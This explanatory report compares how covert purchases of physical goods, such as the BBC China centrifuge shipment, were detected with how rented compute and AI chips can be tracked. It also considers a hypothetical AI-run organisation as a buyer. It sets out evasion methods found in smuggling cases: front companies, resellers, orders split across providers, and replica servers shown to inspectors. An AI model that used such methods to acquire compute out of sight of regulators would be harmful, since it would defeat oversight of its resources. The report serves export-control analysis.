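# Chokepoints in acquiring compute and digital services, compared with physical goods

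## What made covert purchases of physical goods visible?

In trade control, a chokepoint is a stage that a purchase can hardly avoid, where one of a few parties can see the purchase or stop it. Governments have relied on chokepoints for decades to try to keep weapons technology away from other states. Most of the goods that worry them are dual-use, meaning that the same pump, alloy or microchip can serve a civilian factory or a missile plant. An outright ban would hurt too many honest buyers, so governments watch the trade instead. They rely on traces, which are records or physical signs of a purchase, such as a customs form or a crate on a quay, that someone other than the buyer holds or can observe.

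An AI-run organisation is a firm or agency in which AI systems make most operating decisions, including purchases. It would be a different kind of buyer because little of what it needs is shipped. It would need compute, the processing power that trains or runs AI models. It could buy chips or rent compute, which means paying to use a provider's processors over a network. Rented compute is also called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and whether export law covers it is a separate legal question. The organisation would probably also want API access, which is paid use of a model or program on its owner's servers through software requests. It would license ordinary software and hire people remotely for tasks that still require physical work or a human signature. Any of the digital services might come from a reseller, a company that buys a service in its own name and supplies it to others.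 To judge whether such purchases would be detected, it helps to know what exposed covert purchases of physical goods and how often they went undetected.

### How a controlled item is bought abroad

Export control in the US, and broadly in other exporting countries, starts with classification. The seller compares its product with a government control list, which sets thresholds such as the strength of an alloy or the accuracy of a machine tool. The seller can usually export an item below the threshold without a licence, unless the destination or customer is restricted. Sellers mostly classify their own products, so at this stage the seller is the only party besides the buyer with a record of the purchase, in the form of an order, a specification and some correspondence. A careful seller also makes know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and who owns it.

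If the item, the destination or the customer requires a licence, the seller applies for one. In the US, applications for dual-use goods go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. The application lists the goods, their value, the purchaser, the intermediaries and the end user, meaning whoever finally uses a good or service rather than whoever ordered it. This gives the government a record before the goods move. Often the government also has an end-user statement, a signed declaration of what the goods are for, usually with a promise not to pass them on. A front company can sign one as easily as an honest firm can, but the signature ties a named person to the lie if it is discovered.

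The goods then have to travel. A freight forwarder, which books cargo space and prepares the papers for the seller, learns the collection and delivery addresses and who is paying. The shipping line enters the cargo on the ship's manifest. The exporter or its forwarder files a customs declaration giving the description, tariff code, value and consignee. The importing country takes its own declaration, so two governments hold separate records of the same consignment. Payment leaves records at the banks on both sides. If the buyer pays by letter of credit, the bank releases the money only against the shipping documents, so a clerk with no stake in the goods has to read them. At delivery, hauliers and warehouse staff see the goods arrive at an address. In a small share of cases, officials also carry out an end-use check, visiting the site to see whether the goods are there and how they are being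 used.

At most of these eight steps, a different outsider learns something about the purchase. But these outsiders' paperwork played almost no part in one of the best-documented interceptions.

### The BBC China

On 4 October 2003, the authorities at Taranto, in southern Italy, searched the German-owned freighter BBC China and removed five containers bound for Libya. The containers held parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The parts came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme who had sold its technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had ordered 10,000 of the network's more advanced centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004).

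A statement by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) describes how the parts were made. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, placed a one-off order worth about 13 million ringgit (roughly $3.4 million at the time) with Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a machine shop near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. He sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, to help run the job. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from Bikar Metal, the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, machined it into 14 types of component, and shipped the parts to Dubai in four lots between December 2002 and August 2003.

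Classification was the first step to fail, because the parts were hard to identify. The police called the aluminium uncontrolled, and when Malaysia's own nuclear licensing experts saw photographs of the seized pieces, they could not say with confidence that these belonged to a centrifuge. But a June 2002 invoice from Bikar's Asian arm to Tinner, reproduced in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*, also includes tubes of a stronger alloy for centrifuge rotors. Those tubes were on the control lists and would usually have needed a licence, yet the sale went through.

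At the next step, no one could refuse a licence, because Malaysian law did not cover the components. According to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear security, this case first drew international attention to Malaysia's weak export controls. The factory was also not told the true end use. Its staff believed that the parts were for the oil and gas business in Dubai, and the workers still said so when journalists toured the plant, as the Taipei Times (2004) reported.

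Forwarding the goods did not bring in an outsider who might have been sceptical, because Tahir was also the network's shipping agent and used his computer company as cover, according to President George W. Bush's *Remarks at the National Defense University* (2004). The consignees in Dubai were trading companies. One delivery note named one Dubai firm, but the goods went to another on Tinner's instructions. SCOPE's papers traced the goods only as far as Dubai, and the police found none that mentioned Libya.

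Accounts of the ship's papers conflict. Bush said the manifest listed the containers as full of used machine parts, but the US officials in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* said the cargo was not on the manifest. Either way, the manifest would have given a customs officer no reason to open the containers. The clearest detail about payment comes from an earlier deal, and it suggests that payments were also hard to detect. Tahir told the Malaysian police that an Iranian buyer paid for two containers of used centrifuges with about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

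The scheme failed in transit because American and British intelligence had penetrated the network. According to Bush, they identified the shipment, followed it from Malaysia to Dubai and watched the transfer to the BBC China. According to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*, they then told the German government, someone contacted the shipping company, and a US Navy vessel escorted the freighter to port. The commission that reviewed US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction in 2005 credited "a variety of innovative collection efforts" in its Libya chapter, *Case Study*, but kept the details secret. Dawn reported that Tinner, who had supervised the production, later claimed on Swiss television that he had tipped off the Americans.

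US officials at first credited the operation to the Proliferation Security Initiative, a programme in which states cooperate to search suspect cargo. But Boese, in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, quotes the former assistant secretary of state John Wolf as saying that the operation was "separate" and grew out of the earlier effort to track Khan. Intelligence officers found the centrifuge parts because they knew where to look, not through a routine check, and the shipment's physical form gave them a place to intercept it. A cargo from the Gulf to Libya goes through the Suez Canal or all the way round Africa, and it spends days aboard one ship whose owner answers to a government.

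Even with that advantage, the search missed another container of centrifuge parts aboard the same ship, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to Kerr's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya*. The inspectors learned of the container because Libya, which had by then renounced its weapons programme, told them. Tahir also claimed that he got electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure.

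The physical evidence was far more useful afterwards. The wooden boxes bore SCOPE's logo. Tinner had taken back his drawings, erased the files and, staff said, taken the hard disk from his computer, but SCOPE still had its delivery notes and Bikar its invoices. The seizure also led to a raid in Johannesburg, where, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, officials found a system for operating 1,000 centrifuges. IAEA inspectors also detected enriched uranium in samples from centrifuges already in Libya, although Libya said it had never run nuclear material through them. The most likely explanation was contamination from earlier use in the country that supplied them, which had not been cleaned off.

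Authorities sometimes detect covert shipments from paperwork alone, or almost alone. In 2024 Italian police at the port of Gioia Tauro found military drones disguised as wind turbine parts and reportedly bound for Benghazi. They said odd shipping routes and anomalies in the customs documents had led them to the containers. But the defence publisher Janes notes that Italy had reportedly also received US intelligence about the shipment.

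### Six tests for any purchase

The features that made the Libyan order risky for its buyers can serve as tests for any purchase an organisation makes, whether it is delivered by ship or over a network.

1. Few sellers or passages. Aluminium has many sellers, and there are plenty of machine shops. The sea route offered few alternatives. The hardest parts to make also held the project up: when Libya gave up its programme, no rotating parts for the advanced centrifuges had arrived.
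2. A record made by someone other than the buyer. Tinner could erase the files at SCOPE, but he had no access to the metal dealer's books.
3. A record outsiders can obtain. SCOPE's delivery notes lay in a filing system for months. Malaysian police read them only after the CIA and MI6 had come to ask for help in November 2003.
4. A named, answerable person. The German shipping company could be reached, and it cooperated. A trading company in Dubai that exists to receive boxes is a name, but there may be nobody behind it who has anything to lose.
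5. Supply that can be refused or withdrawn. Bikar could have declined the order and Italy could seize the cargo. After delivery the seller of a physical good has no such power, so a refusal has to come early.
6. Use that can be inspected. In January 2004 inspectors in Libya found the advanced centrifuge parts boxed and unopened, which supported Libya's claim that it had not begun to assemble them.

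The case began with a source inside Khan's network or close to it, which the tests do not cover. The network needed middlemen, machinists and shippers in several countries, any of whom could have informed on it. An organisation that runs mostly on software would have fewer people for an intelligence service to recruit, so detecting it would depend more on whether its suppliers' records could raise suspicion without a source. The records for the BBC China shipment did not raise suspicion on their own.

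### How much gets through

Russia is the best current example of what physical controls can and can't do. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a coalition led by the EU, the US, the UK and Japan restricted 50 types of goods that matter most to its weapons industry, from integrated circuits to machine tools. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) finds that Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half in value and have not recovered, even though its factories need them more than before. About three quarters of these imports now come from China. By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of around 300%, although its premium across all suppliers stayed below 50% for most of the war.

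Risinger and Hilgenstock's method bears on the second and third tests. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so they used its trading partners' export figures, which they estimate cover 97–98% of the imports. Outsiders could still count most of Russia's purchases because customs offices elsewhere had recorded them.

Counting the foreign parts in Russian weapons has not stopped the supply. TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month* reported in August 2026 that Ukraine says it found 5,816 foreign parts in 202 Russian weapons systems. A few weeks later, *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that dozens of American and European components still go into Russia's ballistic missiles. Hong Kong took over much of the trade in processors and other integrated circuits, which may mean that Western-made chips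 are still reaching Russia by a longer route. Prosecutors allege that smugglers have used similar intermediaries for AI servers.

Visits to the end user are the strongest of the eight steps and by far the rarest. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. The agency processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one pre-licence visit for every 560 applications. The ratio is approximate because the two periods overlap by only nine months. The application count excludes exports that need no licence.

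The State Department checks arms exports through a separate programme called Blue Lantern. Somewhat less than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Officials choose cases partly because they look risky, so this share isn't the failure rate for arms exports in general.

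## What changes when a good is rented or used over a network?

Most of the records in the Libyan case existed because goods had to be physically moved. An organisation that rents compute opens an account with a provider, supplies a payment method and sends its work to the provider's machines over the internet. The provider sends back the results and a bill. No freight forwarder, shipping line or customs office takes part, and ordinarily no public authority handles the transaction. Of the steps in a physical purchase, only the order, the payment and any checks the seller chooses to make remain.

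The purchase is also harder to identify as a single event. A buyer can split its order among several providers, go through a reseller, or move work from one country to another within minutes. The provider may move the work too. Bromley and Maletta (2018), in *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, note that material in a cloud service can move quickly between locations depending on use and need, so even an honest customer may not know which country its data are in.

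When the rental ends, the provider gives the chips to the next customer. The earlier job leaves no physical evidence comparable to the logo on SCOPE's boxes or the uranium traces in the used centrifuges. An investigator a year later has to rely on whatever logs the provider kept.

### The precedent of intangible transfers

Export-control officials have dealt with a version of this problem for years under the name "intangible transfer of technology", which means passing on controlled software, technical data or know-how electronically or by word of mouth. Bromley and Maletta, who studied the subject at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), give the examples of emailing controlled data to another country and travelling abroad to teach a workshop on a controlled process. They class carrying a CD-ROM of controlled software abroad as a tangible transfer. That kind is easier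 to police, because a customs officer can find the disc. By 2003 licensing authorities were seeing significantly more controlled data move electronically.

In 2006 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, agreed best practices for controlling intangible transfers, such as sending controlled information by email. In 2018 Bromley and Maletta still listed controls on software and technology among the hardest for governments to apply. Some of the difficulty is unrelated to networks, since officials struggle to decide whether a particular manual contains controlled information even when it is on paper. But an intangible transfer may also leave no clear physical trace, which makes it harder to prevent the transfer or to prove afterwards that anyone broke the law.

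Enforcement therefore relies heavily on companies and universities to police themselves. A firm may have to record every email, upload and download that contains controlled data, and check the nationalities of people attending a presentation. Conscientious firms do this at some expense, but a firm that intends to break the rules has little reason to keep incriminating records.

Governments have also struggled to write the rules. When the Wassenaar states added "intrusion software" to their control lists in 2013, the technology industry objected so strongly that the US delayed adopting the controls and pressed for new wording. Cloud computing raised further questions, such as whether an upload counts as an export, whether the server's location matters more than the downloader's, and whether the customer or the provider needs the licence. States still answer these questions differently, according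 to a SIPRI analysis reported in WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025).

Rented compute is in one respect harder to control than the precedent suggests. Weapons programmes could rarely get far on intangible transfers alone. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American atomic bomb, and Soviet scientists still needed four years to detonate their own. Bromley and Maletta conclude from cases like this that software and data often have limited effect without hands-on expertise, and that a lack of controlled physical goods often limits the effect further. A programme that received its blueprints by email would therefore usually still have had to buy hardware, which gave the authorities another chance to catch it. Renting compute removes that chance, because the customer uses the hardware without taking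 delivery of anything.

### Why a rental may be easier to control than a sale

Rented compute still runs on physical hardware in a building that belongs to the provider or its landlord. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this makes compute easier to govern than an AI developer's other inputs, such as data and algorithms, which anyone can copy once they are public. According to the paper, compute can be detected, withheld from particular users, and measured. It adds that a few companies dominate the supply chain.

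Compute is detectable, they argue, because large installations need so much equipment and power. Amazon had announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.

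Not all of these properties apply to a customer who rents compute. A large data centre may be easy to find from satellite images, but Sastry and colleagues concede that finding it doesn't show which AI models run inside. They also estimate that running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it. An AI-run organisation that mostly runs existing models could therefore be a small customer in a large, easily found data centre. Excludability applies to it most directly, because the provider can lock out a small customer as easily as a large one.

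Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, argue for preferring rentals to sales. They were advising BIS on whether to restrict foreign customers' use of American cloud services. When a company exports a chip, they point out, the government can control its first destination and first buyer. After that, the owner can resell the chip or use it for something else, and the authorities can punish a violation if they find one but can't step in to stop it. A provider that rents out the same chip supplies only computing time. It can turn away customers from a given country, check a customer's identity repeatedly, measure how much each one uses and shut off access at any stage.

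Providers can measure how much compute a customer uses without new surveillance, because they already charge by the chip-hour. Heim and Egan consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size that a US executive order had singled out for reporting. It would have occupied about 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost roughly $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. Any provider would notice a request that large. In 2023, when chips were scarce, customers usually had to negotiate to get more than 512 of them.

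The argument is weaker for controlling what customers do with the compute. Heim and Egan rate control over end use as "possible" for rentals, but mainly because providers can get some idea of a project's scale from the volume of use. A customer's stated purpose is hard for the provider to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", designed so that they technically cannot see what a customer is doing. Customers can also hide behind shell companies, or keep each order small by spreading the work over several providers. Know-your-customer schemes for providers are meant to close some of these gaps.

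### The six tests applied to a rental

The six tests from the Libyan case show how far the two arguments really conflict.

| Test | Goods sent by ship | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Few sellers or passages | Often many sellers, but few routes | Few sellers of very large clusters, more of small amounts |
| A record made by someone other than the buyer | Invoices, manifests and customs declarations | Usage and billing records, kept for as long as the rental runs |
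| A record outsiders can obtain | Customs offices receive declarations routinely | The provider holds the records, and outsiders need its consent or a legal power |
| A named, answerable person | The exporter and shipping line; the consignee may be a front | The provider; the customer may be a shell company or a reseller |
| Supply that can be refused or withdrawn | Until delivery | At any time |
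| Use that can be inspected | By a visit, which is rare, but the goods are still there | By the provider, within technical and privacy limits, and mostly while the job runs |

A rental does better than a shipment on the second and fifth tests. The provider keeps recording the customer's use until the rental ends, and the customer can't delete those records. The provider can also cut the customer off months after accepting the order.

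The pessimists have the better case on the third test. A customs office receives a declaration whether or not anyone suspects the cargo, and governments publish the totals. Risinger and Hilgenstock could therefore count most of Russia's restricted imports. A cloud provider's usage records are commercial secrets, and no foreign government holds a matching copy. Heim and Egan recommended that the US Commerce Department ask American providers every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region. This would give the department a rough equivalent of trade statistics, though it would still lack figures from providers elsewhere.

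A rental may leave a more detailed record than a shipment, yet fewer people may see it. The record exposes a buyer only if the provider has some reason to check it, and the provider may be reluctant to investigate a paying customer. Withdrawing service is also a weaker sanction than it appears, because a customer that loses its account can try another provider the same day if it needs little enough compute for one to have spare capacity. Libya could not have replaced five containers of machined parts that quickly.

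### Watching a customer and cutting it off

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of power that people tend to group under the word "chokepoint". Economic networks often grow around a few hubs that most users can't easily avoid. A state with authority over a hub may be able to read the information that passes through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design in which one observer could watch many people. The state may also be able to deny others the use of the hub. The paper uses "chokepoint effect" only for this second power, so the term is narrower there than in trade control.

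A state may be able to collect information from a network without being able to shut others out of it. It needs physical access to the hub or legal authority over it, and domestic institutions that let it use that position. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet. SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The US and its European allies can obtain information from it and shut out a country's banks, so long as they agree. On the internet, the US can collect information even without its allies' consent, because so much traffic passes through American companies and exchange points. But it has no domestic institutions that would let it demand that another state be excluded.

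A large cloud provider looks like a hub in this sense. It can observe some of what its customers do and can disconnect them, so a government with power over the provider might be able to do both. But Farrell and Newman add that a commodity with many suppliers and no need for shared network infrastructure probably won't produce hubs. This matters for rented compute because only a handful of companies supply very large clusters, while a few dozen chips are closer to a commodity, and a government would have to watch many more sellers to notice an order of that size. European privacy law also limits the data that commercial internet providers may collect or store, which makes it harder for European governments to monitor users through them.

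The power to monitor a customer and the power to cut off service can also conflict during an investigation. In the Libyan case, intelligence officers watched the cargo for some time before anyone stopped it. A provider that immediately closes a suspicious account can no longer monitor the customer, who may reappear elsewhere under another name.

### Why BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export

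The US has authority over many of the largest cloud companies, but for years its export agency took the view that renting out compute was not an export. BIS (2009) explained why in an advisory opinion, a written answer to a company's question about the rules. Export rules apply to commodities, software and technology that someone ships or transmits. A provider of computing capacity sends the user none of these, so the service falls outside the rules. If the provider also sends controlled software, or an unpublished manual on how to use the service, that transfer can be an export.

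BIS also told the company that a provider is not the exporter of the results a customer produces and takes away, because the customer gets the main benefit. But a customer outside the US can't be the exporter either, since the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States. So neither of them is the exporter unless the provider is acting as the customer's agent. A physical shipment, by contrast, nearly always has an exporter, who must work out whether the goods need a licence.

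An older US rule let exporters ship some computers abroad under a licence exception, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS decided that the condition did not apply to a cloud service that draws on many machines at once, where nobody can tell which machine a given user has reached.

Finally, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries, and Treasury sanctions could apply separately. Under these rules, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the service would give such assistance. But the company seeking the opinion had told BIS that providers could not see what programs their customers ran, and a provider that knows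 neither the program nor the customer's nationality will seldom have such knowledge.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software. A foreign user who runs a program on an American server without downloading it sends data in and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. This applied even to foreign government users of certain encryption programs. In a legal summary of the agency's opinions, DeButts (2014) took them to mean that providers need not police their users. Learn Export Compliance's *Navigating the export implications of cloud computing* compares the provider to a telephone company, which isn't responsible for what its customers say on a call.

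The position is a coherent reading of rules written for goods that physically move, but it meant that the agency best placed to demand providers' records had no general licensing process for doing so. At the end of 2023, as Heim and Egan noted, US export controls still did not stop Chinese companies from renting time on chips that they were restricted from buying. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap for large amounts of compute by requiring licences for the chips in the data centre, so the control still applies to the physical goods.

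## Are AI chips still a physical chokepoint?

Licensing the chips in a data centre works only if the authorities can track the chips. That should be feasible where the chips are made, because very few companies can make them. Far more companies sell them, so a buyer can more easily avoid detection at that stage.

### Few makers, many sellers

Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips own no factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors, using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds those machines. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it so that data arrives fast enough. Three firms supply nearly all of this memory. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026)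 see no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield. They consider a covert factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today and probably for some years to come.

China's efforts to make its own chips suggest that these stages are hard to avoid. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. The estimate includes chips made with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

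| Stage | Main firms | Whom the firm knows as its customer |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Server builders, distributors and some end users |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Chip manufacturers |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Chip designers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Chip designers and packagers |
| Server assembly | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE | Some end users, distributors and resellers |
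| Distribution | TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow | Mostly resellers |
| Resale | Many small firms worldwide | The end user, or a front company |

Most of the firms that could halt production never learn who will use the chips. The end user is usually not named until someone orders a server, and may not be named even then. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that distributors rarely sell to end customers and that the resellers below them are small and scattered. Once a reseller has passed the chips on, Nvidia or the server builder is liable only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. A seller must ask questions when there are warning signs, and it must not deliberately avoid the answers. US law also binds the foreign reseller, but BIS would usually need the foreign government's help to see the reseller's books.

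The law does require sellers to look beyond the delivery address. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is located. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, trace the guidance to confusion over a January 2025 rule that had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the new rule, and exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. One industry source in Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips were exported in the meantime.

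An AI-run organisation in an unrestricted country, with no such parent, could simply order servers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires licences for exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. None of these rules depends on whether people or software run the buying organisation.

### How much of the stock has a known owner

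Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78%, to the companies that own them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same compute), since Epoch counts in that unit. The number of physical chips may be quite different.

Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, about 1.12 million are attributed to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough ceiling on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding, since one party would have to hold nearly every untraced chip to reach it.

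The size of the remainder also depends on how chips are categorized. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Oracle's Nvidia chips were mistakenly counted in the "Other" category until a correction in April. The error inflated that category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about as much as the whole untraced stock.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may also not be. Epoch has traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources. Even a small untraced share matters if a buyer needs only a few chips. Sastry and colleagues thought that a few dozen chips would run one copy of a trained model, so a great many such buyers could go unnoticed among a million untraced chips.

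### How many chips are smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute but only about 3% of the world's. Epoch found indictments and investigative reporting that pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, which is close to the bottom of the range. The rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling, so it relies more on judgement.

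Epoch says the documented chips provide about a quarter as much compute as China bought legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million, close to the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China. So they may have counted some smuggled chips under the companies that first bought them.

Other researchers have looked for smuggling in different records. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs figures, much as Risinger and Hilgenstock did for Russia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia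 in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A sixfold gap is hard to explain by innocent differences in customs recording, such as how each office treats goods in transit. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government and corporate records and finds likely routes through university purchases and transshipment.

Customs officers do catch some shipments. Malaysian law did not cover the centrifuge parts bound for Libya in 2003, but since 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to ship American AI chips onward. In June 2026 its officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with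 AI chips* (2026) reported that Malaysia had intercepted servers declared as electric components. The value of these shipments is small compared with the roughly $3 billion gap in the trade figures.

### The dummy servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server builder, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. One was a co-founder. In December the prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, as a defendant. The charges are unproven but describe the scheme in unusual detail.

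Shao allegedly used his companies as a front to hide that he was buying for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In early January 2025 he visited the manufacturer's California office with Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of the three men charged earlier. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reproduced a photograph of the visit from the indictment. Prosecutors valued the diverted servers at around $2.5 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026).

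OBON, a Bangkok firm, reportedly received servers worth at least about that much. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when all of Thailand has a few hundred. A seller who compared the order with Thailand's capacity would have had good reason to ask questions. According to Grunewald, most of the known cases similarly involve an obscure company that ordered and received far more chips than its business could plausibly use.

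The next safeguard was inspection, but by the time US inspectors came, the real servers had allegedly gone to China, and the conspirators had kept non-working replicas to show them. Avellar and Grunewald add that the replicas carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. During the visit, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

Sometimes a diverted server is found before anyone investigates its route. In late 2026, Gigabyte, another server builder, said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had been shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*. The shipping record gave investigators a place to start, much as SCOPE's logo had in Libya, but only after the server had reached Shanghai.

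### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald notes that this was generally legal so long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. There is some doubt about whether Megaspeed met that condition. Cotton (2025), a US senator, called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees, who said that most of its directors were based in China.

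The investigation has moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents made an on-site check in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

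Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025. Grunewald reports that when Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them and could not find the other 50,000. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, instead attributes a shortfall of the same size to an error in the count Nvidia gave officials of chips sold through its hardware partners. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many were in them. But Nvidia had told Washington it visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware.

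Physical smuggling by Megaspeed is therefore suspected and alleged, but not established, and the company categorically denies it. There is stronger evidence that Megaspeed kept receiving new chips. According to trade records from Malaysia, at least 17,544 GB300 chips arrived there for Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia said that same month that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and had been told it did not. Whichever account is right, Nvidia did not keep new chips from reaching a customer already under investigation.

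### Checks after the sale

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten checks that officials, exporters or independent auditors could carry out within about a year. They rate how reliably each would expose a violation, based on their own judgement rather than tests.

They rate checks on export documents low, because a moderately resourced buyer can forge papers and the trail soon leads to foreign resellers. They rate on-site inspections high, but these take a lot of staff time, and they think even the $450 million requested for BIS's 2027 budget would not fully close the agency's resource gap. BIS's records show what exporters have shipped over time but not what each site holds now, so inspectors may not know what they should find there. After the dummy servers, they recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment works and look for signs of label tampering. A stronger but slower test would use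 a cryptographic key to verify a running chip's identity. Video inspections cost less, but a dishonest operator could stage the scene or feed the inspector AI-generated footage.

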